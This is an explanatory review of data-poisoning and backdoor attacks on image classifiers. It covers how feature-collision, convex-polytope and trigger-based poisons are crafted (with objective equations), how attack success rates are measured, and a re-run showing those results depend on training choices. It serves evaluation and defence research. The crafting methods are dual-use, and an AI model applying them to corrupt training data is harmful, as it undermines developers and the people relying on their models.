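# How data poisoning attack and defense results depend on the training setup

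## What a poisoning result measures and which training choices it depends on

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes part of a machine learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Many developers gather data from the open web or from their own users and cannot check all of it. Open Images, a public image collection, holds about 9 million samples, and Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) point out in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that proper vetting is often infeasible at that scale.

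*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) divides poisoning attacks into untargeted ones, which damage a model's behaviour on a wide range of inputs, and targeted ones, which change it on particular inputs. An owner can notice untargeted damage by testing accuracy. Targeted attacks leave accuracy roughly unchanged, so researchers have to test for them deliberately, and they report the results as an attack success rate (ASR). Published rates range from near zero to 100%, and the same attack can cover most of that range depending on how the researcher trains the victim model (the model that learns from the poisoned data).

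### One experiment from start to finish

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) ran an early experiment whose steps recur in most later work. They attacked a classifier that sorts photographs into dogs and fish. They took InceptionV3, a large pretrained image network, and froze every layer except the last, to train a new last layer on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish.

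The attacker begins by picking a target, an ordinary test photograph of, say, a fish, which nobody will alter. The attacker also picks a base image, here a dog, and then changes the dog's pixels step by step to solve

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2 .$$

Here $t$ is the target, $b$ is the base image and $f(x)$ is the network's feature vector for an image $x$, the 2,048 numbers the network computes just before its last layer. The first term pulls the poison $p$ towards the fish in feature space. The second keeps the poison's pixels close to the dog's, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. A person sees a dog and labels the image "dog", but the network's features for it resemble those of the fish.

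The poison then becomes the 1,801st training image, and the last layer is trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data). To classify the poison as a dog, the layer has to shift its boundary between the two classes. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, which usually put the target on the dog side too, because the target is next to the poison in feature space. The attack counts as a success if the trained model labels the target "dog".

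Shafahi and colleagues repeated this 1,099 times, with a different test image as the target each time, and every attack succeeded. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unmodified test images, fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5%.

That 100% success rate depended on favourable conditions. The attacker knew the frozen network exactly. The last layer also had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images (1,801), so it could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a perfect rate is not generally possible in this kind of training.

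A more general statement of the problem makes it easier to see why such conditions matter. In the notation of Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, for a single target, the attacker chooses perturbations $\Delta$ to solve

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

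The outer problem is to make the loss of the model $F$ on the target $x^t$ small when the label is the attacker's choice, $y^{\text{adv}}$. The inner problem is the victim's training, which produces the weights $\theta(\Delta)$. The attacker must therefore influence a training run that someone else will carry out later. For deep networks, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly while crafting the poison, so every practical attack uses an approximation, usually computed on the attacker's own crafting model. Any difference between that approximation and the victim's training run can make the attack fail.

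### Clean labels, targets and triggers

An attacker who controls the labels can simply add the target photograph to the training set under the wrong label and let the network memorise it, but a human reviewer would notice the wrong label. A clean-label poison is a training example that the attacker alters only slightly, so that its label still looks correct to a reviewer. Most experimenters enforce this with a perturbation bound, epsilon, which limits how much any pixel value can change. A bound of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale is common. The bound is a stand-in for human judgement, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some attacks published as clean-label produce visibly distorted images when the bound is loose or absent.

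Clean-label poisons are also harder for a defender to detect. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), automatic checks can pick up the mismatch between image and label in mislabelled poisons, whereas clean-label poisons are close to legitimate data.

The fish experiment is a targeted attack in the narrow sense, also called a triggerless attack. The attacker wants one particular, unmodified image misclassified. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to misclassify any input that carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Schwarzschild and colleagues give the example of a vision system that fails to identify any person wearing a shirt with a certain symbol on it. A backdoor attacker has to change both the training data and the input at test time, but does not need to know in advance which image they will want misclassified.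 Backdoor attacks can also be clean-label, though *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that these need more poisons and still succeed less often than backdoors with altered labels.

The success rate of a targeted attack measures how often it works across training runs, while a backdoor's success rate measures how thoroughly it worked in one run. In a targeted attack, each trained victim model either misclassifies its target or doesn't, and the rate is the share of trials in which it does. A rate of 90% can mean that 90 of 100 separately trained models misclassified their targets. For a backdoor, the researcher puts the trigger on many test images and calculates the share that receive the attacker's label, which is how *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) defines the rate. A rate of 90% can then come from a single model that misclassifies nine in ten triggered images. The two rates do not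 belong in one ranking unless researchers have measured both the same way, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did by scoring one target image per trial.

Backdoor papers also report clean accuracy beside the success rate, because an owner who tests only on ordinary images can miss a backdoor, as *BadNets* (2017) pointed out. *Prompting the Unseen* lists a backdoored network that misclassified every triggered image but had 93.6% clean accuracy, against 93.7% for a clean network. Detection results should likewise include the share of clean examples or models that the detector wrongly flags.

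Shafahi and colleagues and Geiping and colleagues both count a poisoning trial as a success only when the model assigns the target to the attacker's chosen class, not when it makes any other misclassification. Even this stricter rule counts some successes that the poison did not cause. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checked 9,000 pairs of target image and attacker's class and found 1,135 in which a clean model already predicted the attacker's class, which it excluded before comparing success rates across classes. Half of the targets were images that are especially hard for clean models to classify, so a random sample would contain fewer such pairs.

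### How precise a success rate is

Each trial of a targeted attack ends in yes or no, so the measured rate has the same kind of uncertainty as the share of heads in a series of coin tosses. With observed rate $\hat p$ and $N$ independent trials, the standard error is

$$\mathcal{E}=\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)/N}.$$

If an attack succeeds half the time, the standard error of its measured success rate over 100 trials is $\sqrt{0.25/100}=0.05$, or 5 percentage points. Over 10 trials it is $\sqrt{0.25/10}\approx 0.158$, or about 16 points. A rough 95% interval, two standard errors on either side, runs from 40% to 60% with 100 trials and from about 18% to 82% with 10. Ten trials are barely enough to distinguish a weak attack from a strong one. Small samples have nonetheless been common because each trial requires training another network. Schwarzschild and colleagues count 30, 50 and 10 trials per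 experiment in three of the papers they re-examined, and chose 100 for their own work.

The formula understates uncertainty when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. An attack that fails in all 100 trials gets a standard error of zero, even though its true success rate may be above zero. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore set $\hat p$ to one half in the formula when there are fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, so a single success in 100 trials appears in their tables as 1% ± 5.

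The standard error formula also assumes that trials are independent, which they often are not. Geiping and colleagues draw ten random combinations of target, class and base images and craft one set of poisons for each. On the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, they train eight new victim networks on each set, varying the random starting weights, the order of the images and the random augmentations. For the resulting 80 networks, the formula gives a standard error of at most 5.6 percentage points. But the eight networks trained on the same poisons share a target, and some targets are much easier to attack than others. Geiping and colleagues therefore take the standard error over the ten case averages, which better reflects the uncertainty.

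Xu and colleagues measured how much attack success varies between targets by running the Witches' Brew attack on 100 airplane images from CIFAR-10. They tried to get each image misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and retrained eight victim models per attack. The mean success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the 900 attacks succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time. The hard targets tended to be images that clean models classify correctly from early in training onwards. Among airplane images, the success rate was 47.28% on the 50 most consistently classified and 93.83% on the 50 least consistently classified. The choice of targets can therefore change a result by tens of percentage points even when the training setup stays the same, and a researcher who picks targets by hand, or draws only ten, may get a success rate near either extreme.

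A backdoor success rate measured on 9,000 triggered test images has a standard error of at most about half a percentage point, but that covers only the sampling of test images. If the researcher trained only one victim model, there is no estimate of how much the rate would change with a second.

### The choices an experimenter has to fix

Before running any trial, the researcher has to settle at least the following, and each choice can affect the result.

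- Architecture is the layout of the network's layers, and since poisons exploit the way one network represents images, another network may not respond to them.
- The optimizer is the rule that turns errors into weight updates, and together with its schedule (learning rate, batch size, number of epochs) it determines which of many possible solutions training reaches.
- Normalization rescales pixel values before training, so a victim that normalizes and a crafting model that does not will compute different features from the same poison.
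- Data augmentation applies random crops, flips or mixing to training images, which means that the victim rarely trains on the exact pixels the attacker tuned.
- A larger perturbation bound gives the attacker more room to move a poison's features, at the price of more visible changes.
- The poison budget is the number of examples the attacker may alter, and more poisons generally exert more pull on the final model.
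- Attacker knowledge ranges from white-box (full knowledge of the victim model) through gray-box (partial, for example the architecture) to black-box (none), and the less the attacker knows, the cruder the stand-in for the victim's training.
- Training mode decides which layers can react to the poison: only a new last layer on top of a frozen feature extractor, every layer of an already trained network (end-to-end fine-tuning), or every layer from random starting values (training from scratch).

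Some of these change the threat itself. A black-box attacker is a different adversary from a white-box one, and a company that only trains a new last layer on a public network faces different risks from one that trains the whole network. The poisoning budget and the perturbation bound also change the threat, because they limit what the attacker can do.

The training mode also changes how the attack works. When Shafahi and colleagues trained all layers of a small CIFAR-10 network, their single-poison attack failed. The decision boundary in the last layer hardly moved. Instead, the earlier layers changed so that they again represented the poison like other images of its own class, while the target stayed with its own class. The attack needed around 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target image, to reach a success rate of about 60% on one pair of classes. With 30 trials, the standard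 error on that rate is about 9 percentage points.

The choice of optimizer and the use of random flips are routine training decisions, not part of the threat. An attacker who plants poisons in a web dataset has no stake in whether the victim uses Adam or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and neither optimizer makes the attacker stronger or weaker in principle. If an attack's success rate collapses when the victim randomly flips its training images, the original result applies to a training setup that few practitioners would use. Architecture belongs partly to both groups, because the model owner's choice is routine but whether the attacker knows it is part of the threat.

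Some attacks are more sensitive than others to incidental training choices. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports only modest drops in attack success after large changes to learning rate and batch size, or with standard augmentation. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) poisons language models trained to follow instructions and compares 36 pairs of models, where the two models in each pair differ only in learning rate. All 16 successful attacks occurred at the higher rate, though the experiment covers a single model family.

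The labels for these choices can also be ambiguous. Shafahi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model and its weights but not the training data. Xu and colleagues call their setting white-box because the attacker knows the clean data, the architecture and the training scheme, yet their victims start from fresh random weights that the attacker never sees. Geiping and colleagues call it gray-box when the attacker knows only the architecture. Budgets can be ambiguous too. *Narcissus* (2022) describes the same budget as 0.5% of the target class and as 0.05% of the training set. Both come to 25 images on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes.

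Papers have seldom made these choices the same way. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the original experiments behind four clean-label attacks. Two of the papers never tested a victim trained with SGD, the usual optimizer for image networks, and only one used data augmentation. One trained its victims from scratch, while the others used networks pretrained on clean data. The tightest perturbation bounds in three of the papers were 8, 16 and 25.5 out of 255, and the fourth set no bound.

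## Four image attacks re-run with one training choice changed at a time

The four papers used such different setups that their published success rates could not show which attack was strongest, or whether any of them would work on an ordinary victim. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced a main experiment from each paper as closely as they could and used the resulting success rate as that attack's baseline. They then changed one part of the setup at a time and ran another 100 trials for each change. For every trial, they randomly picked one of ten trained copies of the network, a target image, a base class and the base images to alter.

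Feature collision (FC) and convex polytope (CP) are targeted attacks, while the clean-label backdoor (CLBD) and the hidden-trigger backdoor (HTBD) are backdoor attacks. In all four, the attacker alters images by optimizing an objective on a crafting model. The objective determines which parts of the victim's training must resemble the crafting model for the attack to work.

### Feature collision and convex polytope

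In feature collision, the method used in the dog-and-fish experiment, the attacker alters a base image until the network computes nearly the same features for it as for the target. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) write in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that the target takes the poison's label if the distance between the two in feature space is smaller than the poison's margin, its distance from the decision boundary. This condition applies to one particular network. Another architecture, or the same architecture after a different training run, computes different features, so two images that coincide in one feature space can be far apart in another.

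The FC baseline uses the harder version of the attack, in which the victim retrains every layer. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small variant of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on clean CIFAR-10. They used it to craft 50 poisons, each with the target image laid over the base image at 30% opacity, then trained the network for 20 more epochs on CIFAR-10 with the poisons included. They did not limit how much any pixel could change.

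This rebuilt attack succeeded in 92% of trials, compared with about 60% in the original end-to-end experiment. Shafahi and colleagues had reached 53% on randomly chosen airplanes and 70% on the 50 airplanes that the clean network classified with the least confidence. The rebuilt version fine-tunes for twice as many epochs, though at a slightly lower learning rate, and the extra epochs may explain some of the gap. The drops in FC's success rate are therefore measured from a higher baseline than the original end-to-end experiments ever reached.

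Zhu and colleagues saw two weaknesses in feature collision. Forcing each poison to match the target in hundreds or thousands of feature values tends to leave visible traces of the target in the poison, and the match often fails in a network the attacker has not seen. Their convex polytope attack surrounds the target with several poisons instead. For one crafting network $f$, a target $x_t$, poisons $x_p^{(j)}$ and base images $x_b^{(j)}$, the attacker solves

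$$\min_{\{c_j\},\{x_p^{(j)}\}}\;\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\big\|f(x_t)-\sum_j c_j f(x_p^{(j)})\big\|_2^2}{\|f(x_t)\|_2^2}\quad\text{where}\quad c_j\ge 0,\;\sum_j c_j=1,\;\|x_p^{(j)}-x_b^{(j)}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The attacker searches for poisons and weights $c_j$ that make the weighted average of the poisons' features match the target's features. With two poisons, the target has to lie on the line segment between them in feature space, and with five, inside the solid figure whose corners are the poisons. No poison needs to be close to the target.

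The method relies on a short proof that every linear classifier that fits the poisons mislabels the target exactly when the target lies in the poisons' convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages. A linear classifier assigns a class to every point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities. These points form a convex region, which contains every weighted average of its own points. If all the poisons fall in the region for "ship", so does a target in their convex hull. For any target outside the hull, some linear classifier gives all the poisons one label and the target another.

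The guarantee requires that the victim fit the poisons and that the features stay fixed during training. Zhu and colleagues met the first condition by choosing the victim's settings so that it overfitted its 500 fine-tuning images. They argue that a rational victim would usually overfit, because accuracy on new images often keeps improving after the training loss has levelled off. The second condition holds when the victim retrains only the last layer. When victims retrained every layer, the attack almost never worked until Zhu and colleagues applied the objective at several depths of the network at once. Success then exceeded 60% on every victim whose architecture was among the models used to craft the poisons.

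For the CP baseline, Schwarzschild and colleagues crafted five poisons on a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, changing each pixel value by at most 25.5 out of 255. The victim was the same network, with a new last layer trained by Adam on 50 images per class. The attack succeeded 88% of the time.

### The two backdoor attacks

The CLBD attacker wants the model to associate a small patch with one class, using only images that truly belong to that class. On an easy image, a network has no reason to attend to the patch, because the object itself already gives the label away. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, therefore make the images hard to classify first, so that the model falls back on the trigger. In one version, the attacker adds the perturbation that most increases the crafting model's loss on the correct label:

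$$\hat{x}_p^{(j)} = x_b^{(j)}+\operatorname*{argmax}_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(x_b^{(j)}+\delta,\,y^{(j)};\,\theta\big).$$

Here $y^{(j)}$ is the image's correct label and $\theta$ the crafting model's weights. The attacker then adds the patch. This attack should depend less on the victim's exact weights, because it does not place an image at a particular point in any model's feature space. It works only if the perturbation is strong enough to hide the object and the victim learns features from the poisoned images.

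The baseline meets those needs. Schwarzschild and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 (one trained on images altered to fool it) to perturb 500 images within a bound of 16/255. They added a 3×3 patch in the lower right corner and trained a narrow ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-10 with the poisons. The attack worked in 86% of trials.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) combines a trigger with feature collision. The attacker takes an image $\tilde{x}_t^{(j)}$ from the class to be misclassified, with the patch already on it, and alters a base image until its features match:

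$$x_p^{(j)}=\operatorname*{argmin}_x\;\big\|f(x)-f(\tilde{x}_t^{(j)})\big\|_2^2\quad\text{where}\quad\|x-x_b^{(j)}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The poison shows no patch and keeps its correct label. The victim's last layer learns to give that label to features typical of a patched image, so the model misclassifies a test image when the attacker adds the patch. Like feature collision, this attack depends on the victim computing the same features as the crafting model.

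In the baseline, Schwarzschild and colleagues crafted 800 such poisons on another AlexNet variant, with an 8×8 patch and a bound of 16, and then retrained only the network's last layer with SGD. The rate was 69% in the published paper and 59% in the first version.

### Fine-tuning on data the network has already seen

The FC, CP and HTBD papers describe their setups as transfer learning, which normally means training a network on one dataset and adapting it to another. In the FC and HTBD setups, the victim trains on CIFAR-10, then again on CIFAR-10 with the poisons added. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to letting an attacker change the training data only for the last few epochs. An attacker seems unlikely to have that kind of access in practice.

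They make the same criticism of CP, writing that its fine-tuning images come from the pretraining set. That is true of their rebuilt baseline but not of the original experiment. Zhu and colleagues pretrained their networks on 4,800 images per class and fine-tuned them on 50 held-out images per class. The two sets had the same source and the same ten classes but no images in common. The original is still open to a narrower criticism, because a victim who wants to tell frogs from ships would not usually start with a network that has already learned to do so from thousands of examples.

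### Results

The table gives success rates in percent. Figures in parentheses are from the first version of the paper and appear only where they differ from the published ones. A dash marks a test that does not apply or that the paper does not report. Standard errors are about 5 points or less.

| Change from the baseline | FC | CP | CLBD | HTBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 (59) |
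| Normalization and augmentation, with Adam | 42 | 37 | – | – |
| Normalization and augmentation, with SGD | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Perturbation bound of 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 (56) |
| Features pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Black-box victim | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |
| Target image mirrored | 7 | 40 | – | – |

Every attack's success rate falls to 12% or below under at least one change, but no single change defeats all four attacks. Rates of 1%, 2% and 4% are effectively zero, because a clean model would also produce a few successes by chance. If a network with 87% accuracy spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would give a random target the attacker's label about 1.4% of the time.

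#### Normalization, augmentation and the optimizer

The number of training choices changed in the row for SGD with normalization and augmentation varies by column. The FC baseline used Adam with neither normalization nor augmentation, so all three change. The CP baseline already used normalization, and the CLBD baseline already used SGD. The HTBD baseline used both, so HTBD's fall from 69% to 11% comes from augmentation alone.

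Schwarzschild and colleagues write that models trained with SGD are much harder to poison. Their results support this for CP, whose success rate is 37% with Adam and 12% with SGD when both setups include normalization and augmentation. The results don't support it for FC, which does slightly better against SGD (51%) than against Adam (42%). That 9-point difference has a standard error of about 7, so the optimizer may have made no difference to FC, and normalization and augmentation caused the fall in its success rate.

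Augmentation probably works indirectly here. For the attacks on pretrained networks, the experimenters added it during pretraining, before any poison was present, and the network became much more accurate. The AlexNet variant went from 74% clean accuracy to 86% with normalization, augmentation and SGD, and ResNet-18 went from 87% to 95%. A victim who skipped augmentation, as in the FC baseline, would have to accept a model that misclassifies about one test image in four.

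Better accuracy does not always protect a model, though. When Zhu and colleagues retrained only the last layer, networks that generalized better were more vulnerable, the opposite of the CP result in the re-run. Both results can be correct, because Zhu and colleagues compared architectures, while the re-run compared training recipes for one architecture.

For CLBD, which trains from scratch, augmentation changes the poisoned images directly. A random flip moves the patch from the lower right corner to the lower left, and a random crop can cut it off, but at test time the trigger is always in the lower right. This may be why the attack's success rate falls to 1%.

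#### Architecture and attacker knowledge

FC's success rate drops from 92% to 4% against a ResNet-18 victim. It is also 4% in the black-box test against the same type of victim. The two tests appear to differ only in the model used to craft the poisons, which is the victim itself in the baseline and AlexNet in the black-box test. Knowing the victim therefore did not help the attacker. FC seems to fail because of how ResNet-18 responds to end-to-end fine-tuning.

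HTBD shows the opposite pattern, reaching 18% against ResNet-18 in the architecture test but 2% in the black-box test. The attacker's knowledge matters for HTBD, as its objective would suggest, because the attack needs the victim's features to match the attacker's.

CP's 88% rate against ResNet-18 is the baseline result, because the baseline victim was already a ResNet-18. In the black-box test, the victim is a MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, and CP's rate is 16%. That rate understates the attack that Zhu and colleagues proposed, because the rebuilt version crafted its poisons on a single ResNet-18. Zhu and colleagues crafted on 12 or 18 networks at once, from four or six architectures, and switched off random neurons during crafting so that the poisons would not depend on any one network. Schwarzschild and colleagues themselves report that crafting on several architectures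 helps both CP and FC against victims whose architecture was not used in crafting.

CLBD's black-box success rate equals its baseline of 86% because the baseline was already black-box. The attacker crafted the poisons on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and the victim was a narrow ResNet trained from scratch, with weights the attacker never saw. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used a ResNet-18 victim instead, the rate fell only to 80%. Of the four attacks, CLBD depends least on architecture and is the only one that does not use feature matching.

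#### The perturbation bound

Limiting pixel changes to 8 out of 255 reduces FC's success rate from 92% to 7%. Much of the attack's strength in this setup came from overlaying the target image, and the bound permits only a very faint overlay. Where the base and target differ by 100 levels, a 30% overlay shifts the pixel by 30 levels, nearly four times what the bound allows. FC can succeed with small changes in other settings, however. Shafahi and colleagues repeated their frozen-network attack on dogs and fish with a bound of only 2 out of 255, and it still succeeded every time.

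Tightening the bound cuts CLBD's success rate from 86% to 10%. The bound applies to the finished poison, including the patch, so a tighter bound weakens both the noise that hides the object and the patch the model is meant to learn. CP's success rate drops only 8 points, from 88% to 80%, although its baseline bound was three times as loose. Surrounding the target evidently takes smaller changes than colliding with it.

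#### Transfer from a different dataset

CP works better when the victim's training setup is more realistic. The attack succeeded in all 100 trials against a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of similar small images in a hundred other classes, and then adapted to CIFAR-10. This is probably because features learned on other classes separate the ten new ones less cleanly, so images of frogs and ships lie closer together and a few poisons can surround a frog image more easily. The result is bad news for companies that adapt public networks in roughly this way, and it runs against the general direction of the paper.

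Schwarzschild and colleagues say that proper transfer learning improves every attack except CLBD. Their test also replaces AlexNet with ResNet-18, so the fairer comparison is with the ResNet-18 row. Compared with that row, FC rises from 4% to 16% and HTBD from 18% to 25%, though both are well below their AlexNet results of 92% and 69%. The gain for HTBD is about as large as its sampling error, so only the results for CP and FC clearly support the claim. CLBD drops to 2%, because its trigger works by becoming part of what the network learns from the start, and a network that already has good features gains little from learning the patch.

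These tests mostly change one condition at a time, so they cannot show the combined effect of several changes. CP still works when tested separately with a ResNet-18 victim, a tight bound and a new dataset, but it scores far lower in the same paper's fixed benchmark, which combines all three with augmentation and SGD.

#### Targets, patches and classes

An attacker who wants a particular car to go unrecognized does not know which photograph of it the system will see. To roughly imitate this problem, Schwarzschild and colleagues crafted poisons for one image and tested the model on its mirror image. FC succeeded 7% of the time and CP 40%. Flipping reduced FC's success more, which is consistent with its poisons containing a faint copy of the target in its original orientation. Neither baseline network saw flipped images in pretraining, so the test may exaggerate the problem for networks that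 did.

The success rates of the backdoor attacks depend heavily on patch size. HTBD's rate is 69% with its original 8×8 patch, 33% with a 5×5 patch and 20% with a 3×3 patch. CLBD's rate is 86% with its original 3×3 patch, 97% with a 5×5 patch and 100% with an 8×8 patch. An 8×8 patch covers a sixteenth of a 32×32 image, and an attacker would have trouble keeping it inconspicuous. CLBD leads HTBD by 17 points in the baselines and by 64 points when both use a 5×5 patch.

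The pattern on the patch matters too. CLBD succeeded 2% of the time with HTBD's patch shrunk to 3×3, while HTBD succeeded 51% of the time with CLBD's patch enlarged to 8×8.

The choice of classes mattered less than Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest when they conclude that success depends heavily on the pair. The original FC paper mostly attacked airplanes with frog poisons, and the CP paper attacked only frogs with ship poisons. On these original pairs, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured success rates of 80% for FC and 83% for CP, which are 12 and 5 points below the rates for random pairs. CP's gap is within sampling error. The original pairs were, if anything, harder to attack than random ones, so choosing them did not inflate the earlier results.

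The complaint about sample size is better founded, since the original experiments had 30 trials for FC, 50 for CP and only 10 for HTBD on CIFAR-10.

### Contradictions in the paper and its two abstracts

The paper's text is inconsistent with its tables in several places, so it is worth checking the tables before quoting it. CP's rate under normalization, augmentation and SGD is 19.09% in the text and 12% in the appendix table. A rate measured over exactly 100 trials would be a whole percentage, so the 19.09% may come from an earlier run.

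The appendix also states that HTBD shows no change at a bound of 8 because its baseline already used that bound. However, the baseline's description gives the bound as 16, and the table shows a fall of 10 points (3 in the first version). The fall is small enough to be noise, but the stated reason for expecting none is wrong. Elsewhere, the text says that the original CP paper did not consider black-box victims, although its own summary of earlier experiments marks the CP paper as having done so. Zhu and colleagues built the CP paper around that case and tested on two architectures not in their crafting set.

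HTBD's baseline changed from 59% to 69%, but the published appendix still lists the drop from swapping HTBD's patch as 8 points, which is measured from 59%. The drop from 69% would be 18 points.

None of these slips changes the main finding, because the large drops are 40 points or more. They do matter to anyone citing a single number or comparing two attacks with similar rates.

The abstract of the paper's first version calls the strong results in earlier work "in large part, artifacts of inconsistent experimental design", and says the attacks were tested in contrived scenarios and fail in realistic ones. In the milder conference abstract, Schwarzschild and colleagues say the attacks are "highly sensitive to variations in the testing setup" and "may not generalize to realistic settings". The experiments support the milder wording better, because CP had a perfect score under transfer from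 CIFAR-100, which is a realistic setting.

### A wider grid of backdoor experiments

Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) ran a similar study at about the same time, *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, which covered only backdoors and used a simpler kind of poison. They pasted a trigger onto training images and gave them the attacker's label, so a careful reviewer could catch the mislabelled images. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fine-tuned them on the poisoned data. They varied the architecture (ResNet-50, NasNet and the smaller NasNet-Mobile), the dataset (CIFAR-10 and a set of about 4,200 flower photographs) and the trigger.

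Which trigger worked better depended on the dataset. A faint pattern of sine waves across the whole image succeeded 90% of the time with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 but only 24% of the time with the same network on flowers. A black square succeeded 74% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 75% on flowers. A paper that tested on only one dataset would have missed this reversal.

Attack success also depended on architecture. On flowers, the black square succeeded 75% of the time against ResNet-50, 65% against NasNet and 33% against NasNet-Mobile. The comparison is imperfect because the networks did not learn their task equally well. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 reached a clean accuracy of only about 74%, against 93% for NasNet. Each rate is also an average of only five runs on flowers or ten on CIFAR-10, one for each class the attacker might choose.

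The attacker's choice of source images affected the attack's success even when the number of poisons was fixed. Truong and colleagues took the poisoned images either from one class or from all the other classes. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 58% with one source class and 97% with many. They suspect that the model more easily learns to associate a trigger with the label when the trigger appears on many kinds of object.

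On the victim's side, they tested four regularizers, which are extra terms or steps in training that constrain what the network learns, each in 50 runs with ResNet-50 on the flower data. The most effective, the soft nearest neighbours loss, acts on how images of the same class group together in feature space. It reduced average attack success from 82% to 51%, though results varied more from run to run than with the other regularizers. A second round of training on a small clean dataset reduced attack success much further and hardly changed clean accuracy. The black square's success rate with ResNet-50 on flowers fell to 8%, and the highest remaining rate in the main grid was 18%, for NasNet. However, triggers that covered the whole image at high opacity sometimes survived the clean training.

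Truong and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had evaluated how the optimizer affects backdoors. The four-attack study does not evaluate this, because both of its backdoor baselines already used SGD. Both studies find that architecture and trigger can each move a backdoor's success rate by tens of points. Their agreement is some added evidence for this, since the two groups used different kinds of poison and different training modes.

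### Whether a proof of concept needs a realistic victim

The FC, CP, CLBD and HTBD papers can be defended as proofs of concept. Before 2018, it was reasonable to hope that correct labels protected a dataset, and one working attack on any network was enough to show that they did not protect it. On this view, the experimenters were free to choose whichever victim network made the mechanism easiest to study. Shafahi and colleagues explain that they also had a practical reason to keep their network and dataset small, since each measurement required retraining the whole network hundreds of times. Schwarzschild and colleagues accept part of this argument in their published abstract, where they call the earlier work "valuable prototypes".

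This argument supports the claim that such attacks are possible, but not two other claims in the same papers. First, Shafahi and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both warn that an attacker could leave poisoned images on the web for a data-collection program to pick up. That attacker cannot choose the victim's architecture or stop the victim from using augmentation, so a success rate measured on a victim without augmentation is weak evidence about this danger. Second, Zhu and colleagues present CP as an improvement on FC. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that the comparison put a pixel bound on CP's poisons but only a looser penalty on FC's, and they found a much smaller gap when both attacks worked under the same rules.

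The proof-of-concept argument also limits what a failed re-run can prove. Apart from the details they changed, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran each attack as published, with settings chosen for a different victim. A real attacker who expected a ResNet-18 with augmentation would design the attack for it. In the CP paper, adapting the objective raised the attack's success rate against end-to-end training from almost zero to more than 60% on familiar architectures. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that HTBD, the hidden-trigger attack, is ineffective against networks trained from scratch, and presents a redesigned version that works on them, including in black-box tests.

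## A common benchmark for poisoning image classifiers

Changing one part of a setup at a time shows how fragile an attack is, but not which of two attacks is stronger, because each attack still starts from its own baseline. To compare attacks directly, Schwarzschild and colleagues also published a benchmark, a fixed set of conditions for scoring poisoning attacks on image classifiers. They applied it to the four attacks they had re-run and to two newer ones, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew.

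### What the benchmark fixes

The benchmark has two tests on CIFAR-10. In the transfer test, the victim takes a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, freezes it and trains a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 250 from each class. The attacker can alter 25 of these images. In the from-scratch test, the victim trains every layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the attacker can alter 500. In both tests, the attacker can alter 1% of the training set, which is 10% of the class the base images come from.

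Unlike the victims in the original FC and HTBD experiments, the victim here has a reason to reuse an existing network, because the transfer dataset is small. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on its 2,500 images reaches about 60% clean accuracy, while one that starts with CIFAR-100 features reaches about 80%.

To judge whether the budget was realistic, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 images (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog"). They concluded that a tenth of a class is already a large budget. That holds for an attacker who controls one source, but someone who can post images on several sites could exceed it.

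The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, a limit borrowed from research on images altered at test time. A backdoor attacker may use any 5×5 patch as the trigger, with the size fixed so that no attacker benefits from a larger one. Victims train with SGD on batches of 128 images, using normalization, random crops and horizontal flips. When training from scratch, they use 200 epochs and a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. In the transfer test, they train the last layer for 40 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, which drops to 0.001 after epoch 30.

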